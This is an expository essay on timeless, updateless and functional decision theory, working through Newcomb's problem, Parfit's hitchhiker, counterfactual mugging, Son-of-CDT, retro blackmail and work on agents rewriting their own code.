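# Whether agents that are not expected-utility maximisers, including people, can adopt timeless decision theory

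## The decision theories and the question

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it can't be sure what each option will lead to. Timeless decision theory (TDT) is one of several answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, sketched it in blog posts in 2009 and set it out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). An agent that follows TDT chooses as if it were determining the output of the computation that produces its choice. It therefore reasons as though it were also determining the choice of any copy running the same computation, and the prediction of a forecaster who has already worked out what it will do.

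Yudkowsky wrote timeless decision theory (TDT) for an idealised agent that maximises expected utility and can rewrite its own code. People can't rewrite their code, and their choices between gambles often break the rules of expected utility. So it isn't obvious that a person, or a less idealised machine, could adopt TDT.

### Expected utility

An expected-utility maximiser gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks options by their average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability under that option. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions will rank gambles as if it worked this way, whether or not it actually calculates utilities.

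A small raffle illustrates the four axioms. The prizes are a concert ticket, a book and nothing, and Ann likes them in that order. *Completeness* means that for any two gambles on these prizes, Ann either prefers one or finds them equally good; she never finds them incomparable. *Transitivity* means that if she prefers the ticket to the book and the book to nothing, she prefers the ticket to nothing. *Continuity* means that some chance of the ticket, with nothing as the alternative, is as good to her as the book for certain. This lets us assign numbers to her preferences. If that chance is 60%, and we value the ticket at 1 and nothing at 0, then the book has a value of 0.6. A coin flip between the ticket and nothing is worth 0.5, so Ann prefers the book to the coin flip.

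*Independence* is the condition that if Ann prefers A to B, mixing both with the same third option at the same odds leaves her preference unchanged. Suppose Ann rolls a die and wins a prize only on a 1 or a 2. In the first arrangement the prize is the book, and in the second it is the coin flip. The arrangements differ only in the prize, and she already prefers the book, so independence requires her to prefer the first. Its expected utility is also higher, at 0.2 against about 0.17. But many people would be somewhat drawn to the second, thinking that if they will probably get nothing anyway, they may as well try for the ticket. Someone who prefers the book to the coin flip but chooses the second arrangement over the first may understand the odds perfectly well. However, no assignment of utilities will reproduce both choices. Whether a timeless agent has to obey independence is disputed.

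The four axioms settle how to value a gamble once the probabilities are in place. They leave open which gamble a given act amounts to, and the decision theories part company over exactly that. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an act *a* like this:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and the hooked arrow stands for "if the agent were to do *a*, the result would be *o*". The philosopher James Joyce made the point that rival decision theories can share this formula and differ only in how the arrow is interpreted.

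### Newcomb's problem

The standard test of the arrow is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor, right 99% of the time in the past, has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and gone. (Dollars stand in for utility throughout.)

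An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The contents of box B are already there, so the act can't affect them, and the probability *p* that the box is full is the same for both options. Taking only box B is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the CDT agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, and has almost certainly left box B empty.

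Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Here, the probability that box B is full is 99% given that she takes one box, so the expected payoff of one-boxing is $990,000. The probability is 1% given that she takes both, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box.

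The predictor doesn't need to be anywhere near that good. Let *q* be her accuracy, the same for either choice, as the agent judges it in her own case:

- one box: *q* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − *q*) × $1,001,000 + *q* × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − *q* × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when 2,000,000 × *q* > 1,001,000, that is, when *q* exceeds 50.05%. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance because the sure $1,000 is so small compared with the million. A causal decision theorist objects to conditioning on the act at all, and would object just as much if *q* were 100%.

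One-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, and that a rational agent who is unlucky in her predictors is still rational. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that such cases exist. A predictor might enrich only those who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and that would be no argument for choosing alphabetically. But they point out that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision, however the agent reaches it, and that anyone can one-box.

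### How the timeless calculation works

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky sums up the theory in one sentence, which tells the agent to choose as though controlling "the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The argument for including abstract computations in the theory starts from two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to work out 123 × 456. Suppose you have inspected both machines completely but haven't done the multiplication. When you then see 56,088 on the Mars display, you conclude at once that the Venus display shows the same number.

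The ordinary rules for causal graphs (diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects) don't allow that inference. Neither calculator affects the other, and you already know everything about their common origins, so your remaining uncertainty about one should be unrelated to your uncertainty about the other. Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node to the graph for the unknown answer to 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. Yudkowsky and Soares later named the link between two such displays *subjunctive dependence*, which holds when two events both depend on the output of the same computation, whether or not either causes the other.

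The agent's own decision procedure can take the place of the multiplication. One arrow runs from its output to her physical act and another to the prediction, since the predictor modelled that procedure to make the prediction. A CDT agent imagines changing her act but nothing upstream of it, whereas a TDT agent imagines changing the procedure's output, which changes both the act and the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, TDT therefore gives an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, the same figures as EDT.

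EDT and TDT can recommend different acts when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. In the traditional example, the smoking lesion, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion; CDT and TDT agents smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is badly confused, since an agent who can feel her own craving already has that evidence, and they prefer another. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. She sends you a letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and you will pay her $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and you won't pay. You get the letter. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be strong evidence that the house has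 no termites. CDT and TDT agents don't pay, because neither the payment nor any copy or model of your reasoning affects whether there are termites.

### Two test cases: the hitchhiker and the mugging

*Parfit's hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a problem about acting on what one already knows. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she is in the city?

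A CDT agent won't pay, because paying gains her nothing by then. An EDT agent won't either, because she already knows she's safe, so paying would be evidence only that she had lost $1,000. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. If the driver is right 99% of the time about either kind of passenger, the expected cost is $10,990 for someone who would pay (a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying) and $990,000 for someone who wouldn't.

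The TDT agent pays. Yudkowsky explains why in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). The agent knows that she has reached the city, but her arrival depended on her decision procedure, through the driver's reading of her. When she imagines the procedure producing a refusal, she therefore has to recompute whether she arrived, and she finds that she would still be in the desert.

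Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), is a harder problem. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and that the coin came up tails. It now asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again.

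Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a disposition to refuse is worth nothing. If Omega predicts either disposition with accuracy *q*, paying is worth $5,000 × *q* − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − *q*), so paying is better when *q* is above 50.5%. After the toss, the agent who pays loses $100 and gets nothing in return, whereas the hitchhiker who pays has at least had her life saved.

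The original TDT doesn't clearly support paying here. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that CDT and EDT refuse, and lists TDT's answer as seemingly undefined. Read literally, Yudkowsky's formula seems to me to recommend refusing. It computes the consequences of the agent's output given "rest of universe", which includes the coin flip. The flip doesn't depend on anybody's decision procedure, so the formula holds its result fixed. The agent has learned that the coin came up tails, and in that case paying loses $100 and gains nothing.

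Updateless decision theory (UDT) was built for this kind of case.

Wei Dai described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), from the standpoint of someone choosing an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm receives an input, such as "the coin came up tails". It considers every program that might be its universe, finds each place where that program's course depends on the algorithm's output for that input, and returns the output that makes the programs, taken together, run best. It never rules out a program because of something it has observed. The world where the coin came up heads therefore keeps its original weight, and in that world Omega is working out what the algorithm does on tails, so the agent pays.

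A UDT agent follows the policy that was best according to her prior beliefs, even when another action would be better for her given what she has since observed. A policy is a complete plan that says what to do after each possible observation. The original TDT agent does update on what she observes, except for facts that depend on her decision. This exception covers the hitchhiker's arrival in the city but not the result of Omega's coin toss.

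Functional decision theory (FDT) is the later name and statement of the family of theories that grew out of TDT. Yudkowsky and Soares keep TDT's method of altering the output of the decision procedure and tracing what depends on it, but their agent no longer conditions on observations in the ordinary way. An observation only tells her which output she is now choosing, such as the one for "I see a full box" or the one for "I see an empty box". FDT is therefore like UDT in how it handles updating. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to work out from evidence which things in the world depend on a given computation.

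### What "adopting" a decision theory can mean

An agent with access to its own code could adopt TDT by rewriting itself. It would choose the changes using its old theory, so a CDT agent would make only those whose effects are good according to CDT. Yudkowsky claims in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that such an agent would end up with "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT", which other writers call Son-of-CDT.

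Or somebody else could build or train the agent that way. Then the agent doesn't need to be persuaded, and the designer makes the choice, possibly while following a different decision theory. Dai's question about what the algorithm should be is a question for the designer.

A person can accept TDT as the right standard of choice without managing to live up to it, or act as it recommends without accepting it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the million before she chooses. He holds that taking both boxes is rational, though he agrees that nearly everyone who takes only one ends up with a million dollars. Someone who shares his view might gladly take a pill that made her a one-boxer and still think one-boxing a mistake. Will MacAskill, whom the essay *coherent care* quotes, similarly allows that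 defecting against a similar agent can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. The essay argues against reconciling the two judgements in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares also resist it, and would reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of choice endorses.

In the weakest sense, adopting TDT means following rules that imitate it. A hitchhiker who pays because she keeps her promises does what a TDT agent does, without thinking about computations or predictors. The imitation works only in cases the rule covers. She has promised Omega nothing, so she can't use "keep your promises" to decide what to do about the $100.

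### Three questions

One question is whether a CDT agent can use its own reasoning to become an agent that chooses timelessly. The obvious route is self-modification, but Newcomb's problem shows the difficulty. A CDT agent would bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor examines it, but would see no reason to do so afterwards.

A separate question is whether an agent that adopts timeless decision theory has to maximise expected utility. The published theories all assume that it does. Yudkowsky's formula multiplies utilities by probabilities, and recent formal work makes the same assumption. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses several versions of UDT to study when agents preserve their properties over time, and its agents are expected-utility maximisers. But the instruction to choose as if determining the output of a computation contains no reference to utilities.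 In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai called expected-utility maximisation "a temporary placeholder" until somebody solved the problem of uncertainty about mathematics.

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky mentions ad hoc experiments in an online chat room, in which most respondents chose in a pattern that TDT explained better than CDT or EDT did. He gives no numbers, and people can match that pattern in a few puzzles without being disposed to follow TDT. Gary Drescher, a computer scientist who had proposed a rival theory, was more careful in his reply to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. He thought people plausibly aren't hardwired to use TDT and would have to become convinced that acting on it was for the best, even where a predictor had examined them before they were convinced. He was assuming that human choice is flexible enough for such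 an argument to change it. If it isn't, he added, "we can't necessarily get there from here".

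## What a causal decision theorist would turn itself into

The abstract of *Timeless Decision Theory* claims that a self-modifying CDT or EDT agent that may either stay as it is or imitate a timeless agent will choose to imitate the timeless agent "on a large class of problems". This is weaker than the claim that CDT agents turn into TDT agents, because Yudkowsky limits it to some problems and gives the agent only two options. A CDT agent that could write any code it liked would have many more options, and it would rate one of them above both of his.

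### Binding before the prediction

The large class includes problems in which the agent can change itself before the predictor examines it. Yudkowsky imagines people who have acquired the ability to keep to diets by making resolutions that take effect automatically, so that they cannot change their minds. A CDT agent with this ability, who knows that Newcomb's predictor is coming, should resolve to take only box B. The resolution is a physical event that happens before the examination, so it causes the predictor to put the million in the box. If the predictor never errs, the agent should be willing to pay up to $999,000 for the ability to make such a resolution, since without it the agent will take both boxes and get $1,000. Later, with the full box in front of it, the agent may wish it could take the other box as well.

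Philosophers call this *binding*, making it impossible or not worthwhile for one's later self to depart from a plan. Schwarz, a two-boxer, says in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that an agent who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should uncontroversially do so. In his view, the bound agent is a kind of automaton. She takes one box without deciding to, because a decision would draw on what she knows and wants at that moment, and that favours taking both. A TDT agent in the same position decides to take one box and doesn't need to bind itself.

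A CDT agent wouldn't want to bind itself to everything that EDT recommends. In the version of the smoking lesion that *Timeless Decision Theory* uses, a gene gives people both a taste for chewing gum and a tendency to fatal throat abscesses, while the gum offers some protection against the abscesses. An EDT agent refuses the gum because chewing it is evidence of having the gene. A CDT agent who expects to be offered gum has no reason to bind itself to refuse, since doing so wouldn't change its genes. It would therefore like to bind itself to take one box in Newcomb's problem but to chew the gum in this one, as TDT recommends. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the two problems differ in structure, contrary to causal decision theorists who had treated them as the same.

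All of this depends on the agent getting its resolution in first.

### One predictor before the rewrite and one after

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite its code at 7pm. It will play Newcomb's problem twice, once with each of two predictors who never make mistakes. The first scanned the agent's code at 6pm and has already either filled box B or left it empty. The second will scan the agent's code at 8pm. The agent knows all this and considers three programs to run from 7pm onwards: its present one, full TDT, and TDT with an exception that makes it take both boxes whenever the scan came before 7pm.

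Let *p* be the agent's probability that the 6pm predictor filled her box. Nothing the agent does at 7pm can affect that box, so a CDT agent uses the same *p* for all three programs.

| Program from 7pm | Game with the 8pm predictor | Game with the 6pm predictor | Total by CDT's reckoning | Total if the 6pm predictor foresaw the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $2,000 | $2,000 |
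| Full TDT | $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| TDT only for scans after 7pm | $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

Both new programs do far better than remaining a CDT agent, because the 8pm predictor will respond to the new code. But the program with the exception earns $1,000 more than full TDT whatever *p* is, so the CDT agent writes that one.

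The last column assumes that the 6pm predictor could work out from the old code which program the agent would write and how that program would choose. In that case she left her box empty, and the agent finishes with $1,001,000. An agent whose old code led it to write full TDT would have finished with $2,000,000. The CDT agent may know this. It may even be certain that her box is empty, but then it believes that turning down the $1,000 beside it would only lose it $1,000.

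Two commenters in an online discussion of the theory disagreed about whether a CDT agent would have any motive to write the exception. One thought it would not, because at 7pm the agent is choosing an algorithm rather than boxes, and an all-knowing predictor who looked at the code a minute earlier already knew which algorithm it would choose. The other replied that a CDT agent can't use this as a reason. Its decision at 7pm has no effect on a predictor who looked earlier, so writing the exception gains it an extra $1,000. An agent that did count the predictor's foreknowledge as a reason would already be reasoning timelessly, and would take one box without rewriting its code.

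The first commenter later traced the disagreement to an ambiguity in CDT, which in its usual form doesn't cover self-modification, but the two never settled the matter. Suppose the old procedure may pick a general method of choosing but must then leave individual choices to the new method. If the only methods on offer are CDT and full TDT, a strict CDT agent in the example above picks full TDT, which earns it $998,000 more over the two games. It loses $1,000 in the early game but gets the million in the late one. If the old procedure may also dictate individual choices, the agent avoids that early loss by writing the exception.

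Yudkowsky's claim of 2010 belongs to the case with two methods on offer, and there it holds for this example. Even so, it depends on which predictors are coming. If the agent were going to meet only the 6pm predictor, switching to TDT would cost it $1,000 by its own reckoning, and it would stay as it was. For an agent with full access to its own code, restricting the choice to whole methods seems artificial anyway, since an exception clause is just a few more lines of code. (Some people think that human beings escape the problem, because a person who comes to accept TDT is more like someone who has finally understood an argument than like a program that has rewritten itself.)

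### Son-of-CDT

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) work out what program a CDT agent would adopt in general. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent may rewrite itself at time 1, and somebody copies it at time 2. Each of the two copies may rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4.

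At time 1, a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate. The rewrite comes before the copying, so it causes both players to cooperate, and the agent gets 2 instead of 1. If the agent misses this chance, then at time 3 it assigns probability *q* to the other copy cooperating and regards *q* as out of its control. Cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 2*q* + 1, so it does not rewrite itself, and it defects. The other copy runs the same code on the same inputs, so it also defects, and each gets 1.

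The agent wants the same things at time 3 as it did at time 1, but it no longer counts the other copy's behaviour as an effect of its choice. A CDT agent at time 1 can foresee this change and judges it to be a loss, so it will prevent it if it can. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent rewriting itself at time *t* would instruct its successor to always choose whatever would have been best according to a causal calculation made at time *t*.

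This successor is called Son-of-CDT, and *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes it as falling between CDT and UDT. Son-of-CDT chooses as if it controlled everything that is both logically correlated with its choices and a causal consequence of its own creation. It takes one box if the predictor examined Son-of-CDT itself, but two if she examined the CDT parent and worked out from that what the successor would do. Any agents that Son-of-CDT builds will keep the same cutoff, the moment when the original CDT agent wrote the code, rather than use their own creation, because the parent would expect to gain nothing by moving it.

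So Son-of-CDT is stable in a way that CDT isn't, because an agent that follows it would not choose to rewrite itself, even into a TDT agent. But that agent still misses out on $999,000 in the example with two predictors, so the fact that a decision theory recommends its own use isn't enough to show that it is a good theory.

The phrase "after 7pm" was a simplification. Son-of-CDT's choice depends on whether the rewrite causally affects the prediction, and the time on the clock is only a rough guide to that. Suppose a third predictor, at 9pm, reads a backup of the agent's code made at 6pm. Nothing in the backup reflects the rewrite, so Son-of-CDT takes both boxes, as it does with the 6pm predictor. The same goes for an agent so far away that no signal from the rewrite could reach her before she acts. Oddly, if two predictors made the same forecast by the same chain of deduction, one starting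 from the new code and the other from a snapshot taken a moment before the rewrite, Son-of-CDT would take one box from the first and both from the second.

### Retro blackmail

Son-of-CDT does badly with predictors who examined only its parent. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this weakness is more serious than it looks, even if Son-of-CDT does well with everyone else, because anyone who has the agent's original source code can deliberately put it in such a situation.

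They introduce the argument with an ordinary case of blackmail. A rich artificial agent trades on the stock market. A researcher, known for her honesty and for predicting such agents perfectly, has obtained its code and written a virus that would crash the market, costing her and the agent $150 million each. Once she releases the virus, the agent has a day to stop it by paying her $100 million. She hates risk, so she will release it only if she's sure that the agent will pay. A CDT agent that finds the virus already released pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, and the researcher therefore releases it. But if the agent sees the danger before she gets its code, it can bind itself to refuse. She will then see from the code that it would refuse, and she won't release the virus.

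Retro blackmail changes the order of events:

1. The researcher obtains the agent's original code.
2. The agent learns of this and gets a chance to rewrite itself.
3. The researcher works out from the original code how the agent will use that chance, and whether the resulting agent will pay. She releases the virus only if she is confident that it will.
4. If she has released the virus, the agent pays $100 million or loses $150 million.

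At step 2, a CDT agent considers whether to become an agent that refuses. Let *d* be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. She will base her decision on the original code, which the agent can no longer affect, so *d* is the same whether or not the agent rewrites itself. An agent that pays loses *d* × $100 million on average, and an agent that refuses loses *d* × $150 million. Rewriting never helps and will probably hurt, so the agent doesn't do it. The researcher deduces this from the original code and releases the virus, and the agent pays.

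At step 2, a timeless agent reasons that the researcher's forecast depends on the procedure the agent is now running. If that procedure leads to the rewrite, the researcher will have foreseen it and will not release the virus. So the agent rewrites itself, or remains an agent that refuses, and loses nothing.

The CDT agent might even pay to stop someone else from fixing the problem. Soares and Fallenstein say in a footnote that an agent certain that the copy in the researcher's forecast won't accept the fix would spend up to $49 million to avoid the fix itself. The agent expects to meet the virus either way. Spending $49 million and then paying the researcher costs it $149 million, which is $1 million less than it would lose if it were fixed and refused to pay.

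Acting sooner doesn't necessarily help. A CDT agent that considers retro blackmail years before any theft still has no causal reason to protect itself if the future blackmailer will work from its original code. The agent treats that code as a fact about the past, since changing the program it runs now won't change an archived copy.

Making CDT updateless wouldn't be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that selects a whole policy and then carries it out, even after observing that the virus is loose. This version refuses to pay in the ordinary blackmail case, because the researcher reads its code and her decision is an effect of its policy. It still pays in retro blackmail, because her decision isn't an effect of any policy that the agent can now select. Refusing in that case requires TDT's link through a shared computation, which selecting policies doesn't provide.

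Son-of-CDT might have a similar weakness in bargaining. Consider the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose a timeless agent is known to refuse anything under $9.99. A CDT agent about to write a successor assumes that no successor will change this refusal, so it writes one that offers $9.99 and keeps the cent. Critics have pointed out that the timeless agent would need to know its opponent's ancestry. A successor that hid its history, or that left others unsure whether it had ever been a CDT agent, might get much better terms. It's also unclear which agents would count as descendants. Causal reasoners have existed for a long time, so a bargainer who made harsh demands of everything that came after them would have to treat everybody this way.

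### Successors for a world with odd rewards

So far the predictors have rewarded agents for how they choose in the problem at hand. A CDT agent writing a successor has no reason to assume that all predictors will do this. If it expected someone to inspect the successor's code and reward a habit of choosing the first option in alphabetical order, it would consider giving the successor that habit. The successor's design depends on what the agent expects it to encounter, so "Son-of-CDT" names a definite procedure only if we make assumptions about the successor's environment.

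Schwarz has a less silly example, called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes and options are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has tried to predict what the agent would do in the original game. She has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she thinks the agent would take both boxes there, and nothing if she thinks it would take one. Every agent, including a timeless one, should now take both boxes, because the demon's prediction was about the original game and not this one. So an agent that would one-box in Newcomb's problem leaves with $1,000, and one that would two-box there leaves with $1,001,000.

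A CDT agent who expects to face one of these two problems, but doesn't know which, has to weigh them against each other. Let *r* be the probability that it will be Newcomb's problem, and assume that both predictors are infallible and will examine the successor:

- a successor that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem: *r* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × $1,000
- a successor that two-boxes in Newcomb's problem: *r* × $1,000 + (1 − *r*) × $1,001,000

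The one-boxer is better only if *r* is above about 50.03%. Schwarz thinks neither problem is more far-fetched than the other, and that we can't say which disposition would serve an agent better without knowing more about the world. He thinks this counts against the claim that agents following FDT generally do best.

The example shows that nobody should bind herself to one-boxing without some view about which predictors she will meet. It seems weaker as an argument against timeless choice, because a UDT agent doesn't have a fixed rule of taking one box. If its prior beliefs made Newcomb's Revenge more likely than Newcomb's problem, its best policy would be to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem as well. A reader of Schwarz's post also objected that real people often trust others because of their character, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that real people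 care about much besides money, including the other person and doing the right thing, so problems that look like Newcomb's may not have its payoffs.

### What an EDT agent would write

An EDT agent wouldn't write the exception clause in the example with two predictors. It already takes one box from a predictor whose box it hasn't looked into. When it considers what to do at 7pm, it treats its choice of program as evidence of what the 6pm predictor foresaw, so full TDT looks $999,000 better than TDT with the exception.

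EDT agents run into trouble when they learn new information. Soares and Fallenstein put the stock-trading agent in a version of the termite letter. The agent gives a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who predicts the agent perfectly sends it a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. An EDT agent that gets the message pays the $100 million.

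But before any message arrives, the same agent's disposition is no evidence about the scandal, which has a 0.4% chance either way. If the agent is disposed to pay, it gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 99.6% of $100 million plus 0.4% of $150 million, or $100.2 million. If it is disposed to refuse, it gets the message only when there is a scandal, and its expected loss is 0.4% of $150 million, or $0.6 million. So an EDT agent that could rewrite itself beforehand would become an agent that refuses, and EDT, like CDT, fails to recommend itself.

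Lukas Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, argues that the agent would not turn itself into an updateless version of EDT, which picks whatever policy has the best conditional expectation by the agent's original beliefs. In his counterexample, Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the two successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy either a program that never pays or an updateless EDT agent. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy an updateless EDT agent too, and that two such agents would almost certainly act alike. She thinks her own choice of successor is no evidence about anything on Bob's side. Neither the parents nor the successors will see any of the other side's choices.

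If Alice deployed the updateless agent, it would pay. It would treat its own paying as strong evidence that its counterpart, if there is one, pays too, so it would value paying at about −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 and not paying at about nothing. But for Alice, deploying an agent that pays is no evidence about whether Bob's side will send her $10. As far as she can tell, the updateless agent would cost her $1 and bring her nothing, so she deploys the program that never pays. If Bob thinks the same way, they both get nothing, whereas two updateless agents would have left them with $9 each.

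Finnveden suspects that, in general, an EDT agent wants its successor to help those with whom the *parent's* choice was correlated, and doesn't care about correlations that the successor acquires later. The successor would even look for evidence about who those agents were. This resembles CDT, except that a CDT agent's successor is tied to what the rewrite could cause rather than to what it was evidence for. The example depends on neither side being able to see what the other has deployed. If both could see, Finnveden says, the updateless agent would be a much better choice.

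Some people might still prefer the successor of EDT to UDT. The essay *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that this successor should handle any Newcomb-like problem that the original EDT agent anticipated, and that it should do about as well as UDT except "around boundary conditions" at its creation. It might even do better in one respect, because it can learn a good deal before it commits itself. A strict UDT agent acts on beliefs from before it knew anything, and if those beliefs were badly wrong, it may follow a bad policy forever. (Some proponents would therefore let it revise its starting beliefs, which is called open-minded updatelessness.) But according to the essay, an EDT agent with unrestricted access to its own code might start rewriting itself at the moment of its creation, when it is just as ignorant, and might go through a series of increasingly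 strange rewrites before it settled down.

### Whether an updateless agent would keep its procedure

UDT seems more likely to recommend itself. A UDT agent already does what it would have wanted to commit itself to doing, so it shouldn't need to bind itself. Demski and colleagues try to formalise this idea and prove theorems about it. They say that an agent's properties *tile* if the agent has no motive to change them over time.

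Their simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version of UDT in which the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. The theorem assumes policy fairness, meaning that the value of a policy depends only on how it leads the agent to behave. An environment may punish agents for walking east, but not for being written in C++. For any policy that includes a rewrite, such as a robot altering its own circuits with a soldering iron, there is another in which the robot only pretends to use the soldering iron and then behaves exactly as the altered robot would have. The two policies are equally good by policy fairness, so no policy with a rewrite can be strictly better than every policy without one.

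The paper understandably describes this as not very satisfying. An agent that has settled its response to every possible observation in advance never has to trust a later self to work anything out, but real agents do much of their thinking when a situation arises. A useful theorem should cover an agent that can't predict what its later self will do and has to trust it on more general grounds.

UDT 1.0, Wei Dai's original version, is more like this, because it chooses a response to one observation at a time while remaining unsure how it will respond to others. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and after the first press somebody erases its memory of it and tells the agent that this is the second try. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the probability that it presses red the other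 time is above two-thirds, then red is the better choice this time too, and it can end up with $5 instead of $10. A UDT 1.0 agent that foresaw such cases would have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

Demski and colleagues can rule this out by assuming that the agent never faces such a trap, but then the assumption does most of the work. Their most ambitious theorem replaces it with five others:

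- Each rewrite changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, and can't force a further rewrite.
- Making a rewrite is worth the same as pretending to make it, given that the agent was going to respond in the new way anyway.
- The agent's estimate of what it will achieve by choosing its best response later is at least as high as what the best pair of responses, now and later, would achieve.
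- The agent is certain that its best later response, considered alone, is also the best one to combine with its best present response.
- The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which acts that will lead to.

Under these conditions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though the theorem allows it to be indifferent between rewriting itself and staying as it is. The paper describes its results as mathematical sketches, is open about its assumptions, and calls the limits on rewriting severe. It compares the third condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

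The second condition matters most for the comparison with CDT and EDT, because it fails in a case like Finnveden's. Alice's decision to deploy a successor that pays is no evidence about Bob's side, but the successor's own decision to pay is strong evidence about it. A rewrite that forces a response can produce the same behaviour as a later decision to respond that way, but correlate differently with what other agents do. If a UDT agent were in a position like Alice's, it too would have a reason to replace itself.

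A defender of UDT can reply that an environment which treats the two differently is unfair, much like one that punishes programs written in C++. That reply works well against a demon who rewards agents for having the right code, but it is less convincing here, because nobody in Alice's situation is rewarding or punishing a way of thinking. Her decision and her successor's resemble the decisions of different agents. A human programmer who decides today what a machine will do in a thousand years is probably reasoning like other human programmers. If she leaves the choice to the machine, it may by then be reasoning like other machines, and its choice would be correlated with theirs.

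## Other ways from causal to timeless reasoning

A CDT agent that rewrites itself becomes Son-of-CDT because it judges each rewrite by its effects. But an agent can also come to one-box without CDT recommending the change. It might change its mind about what its choices affect, or about which decision theory is right. And people may never have been CDT agents.

### Learning which arrows to draw

In *ACDT* (2020), Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, keeps CDT's rule for choosing but lets the agent doubt its causal graph. Like a CDT agent, an ACDT agent cuts the arrows that run into its decision, but it also considers graphs with extra arrows from the decision to anything else, including the prediction. It looks for the graph that best fits its experience, and then chooses as a CDT agent would on that graph. (The name is short for "(a)causal decision theory".)

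Suppose the agent practises Newcomb's problem with play money. It takes one box in some rounds and both in others, sometimes for arbitrary reasons, such as whether a word it has thought of has an even number of letters. Box B is full whenever it takes one box and empty whenever it takes both. A graph with an arrow from the choice to the prediction fits these results far better than a graph without one, so the agent takes one box when it plays for real money. Armstrong takes no position on whether the arrow runs backwards in time or is shorthand for a predictor who has studied the agent.

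The agent also learns from practice which arrows to leave out. In the termite problem, it first considers an arrow from paying to the termites, which is in effect the arrow that leads an EDT agent to pay. After enough letters and houses, it finds that its habit of paying or refusing changes how often the letters arrive but not how often there are termites, so it refuses to pay. A CDT agent refuses from the start, without needing this evidence.

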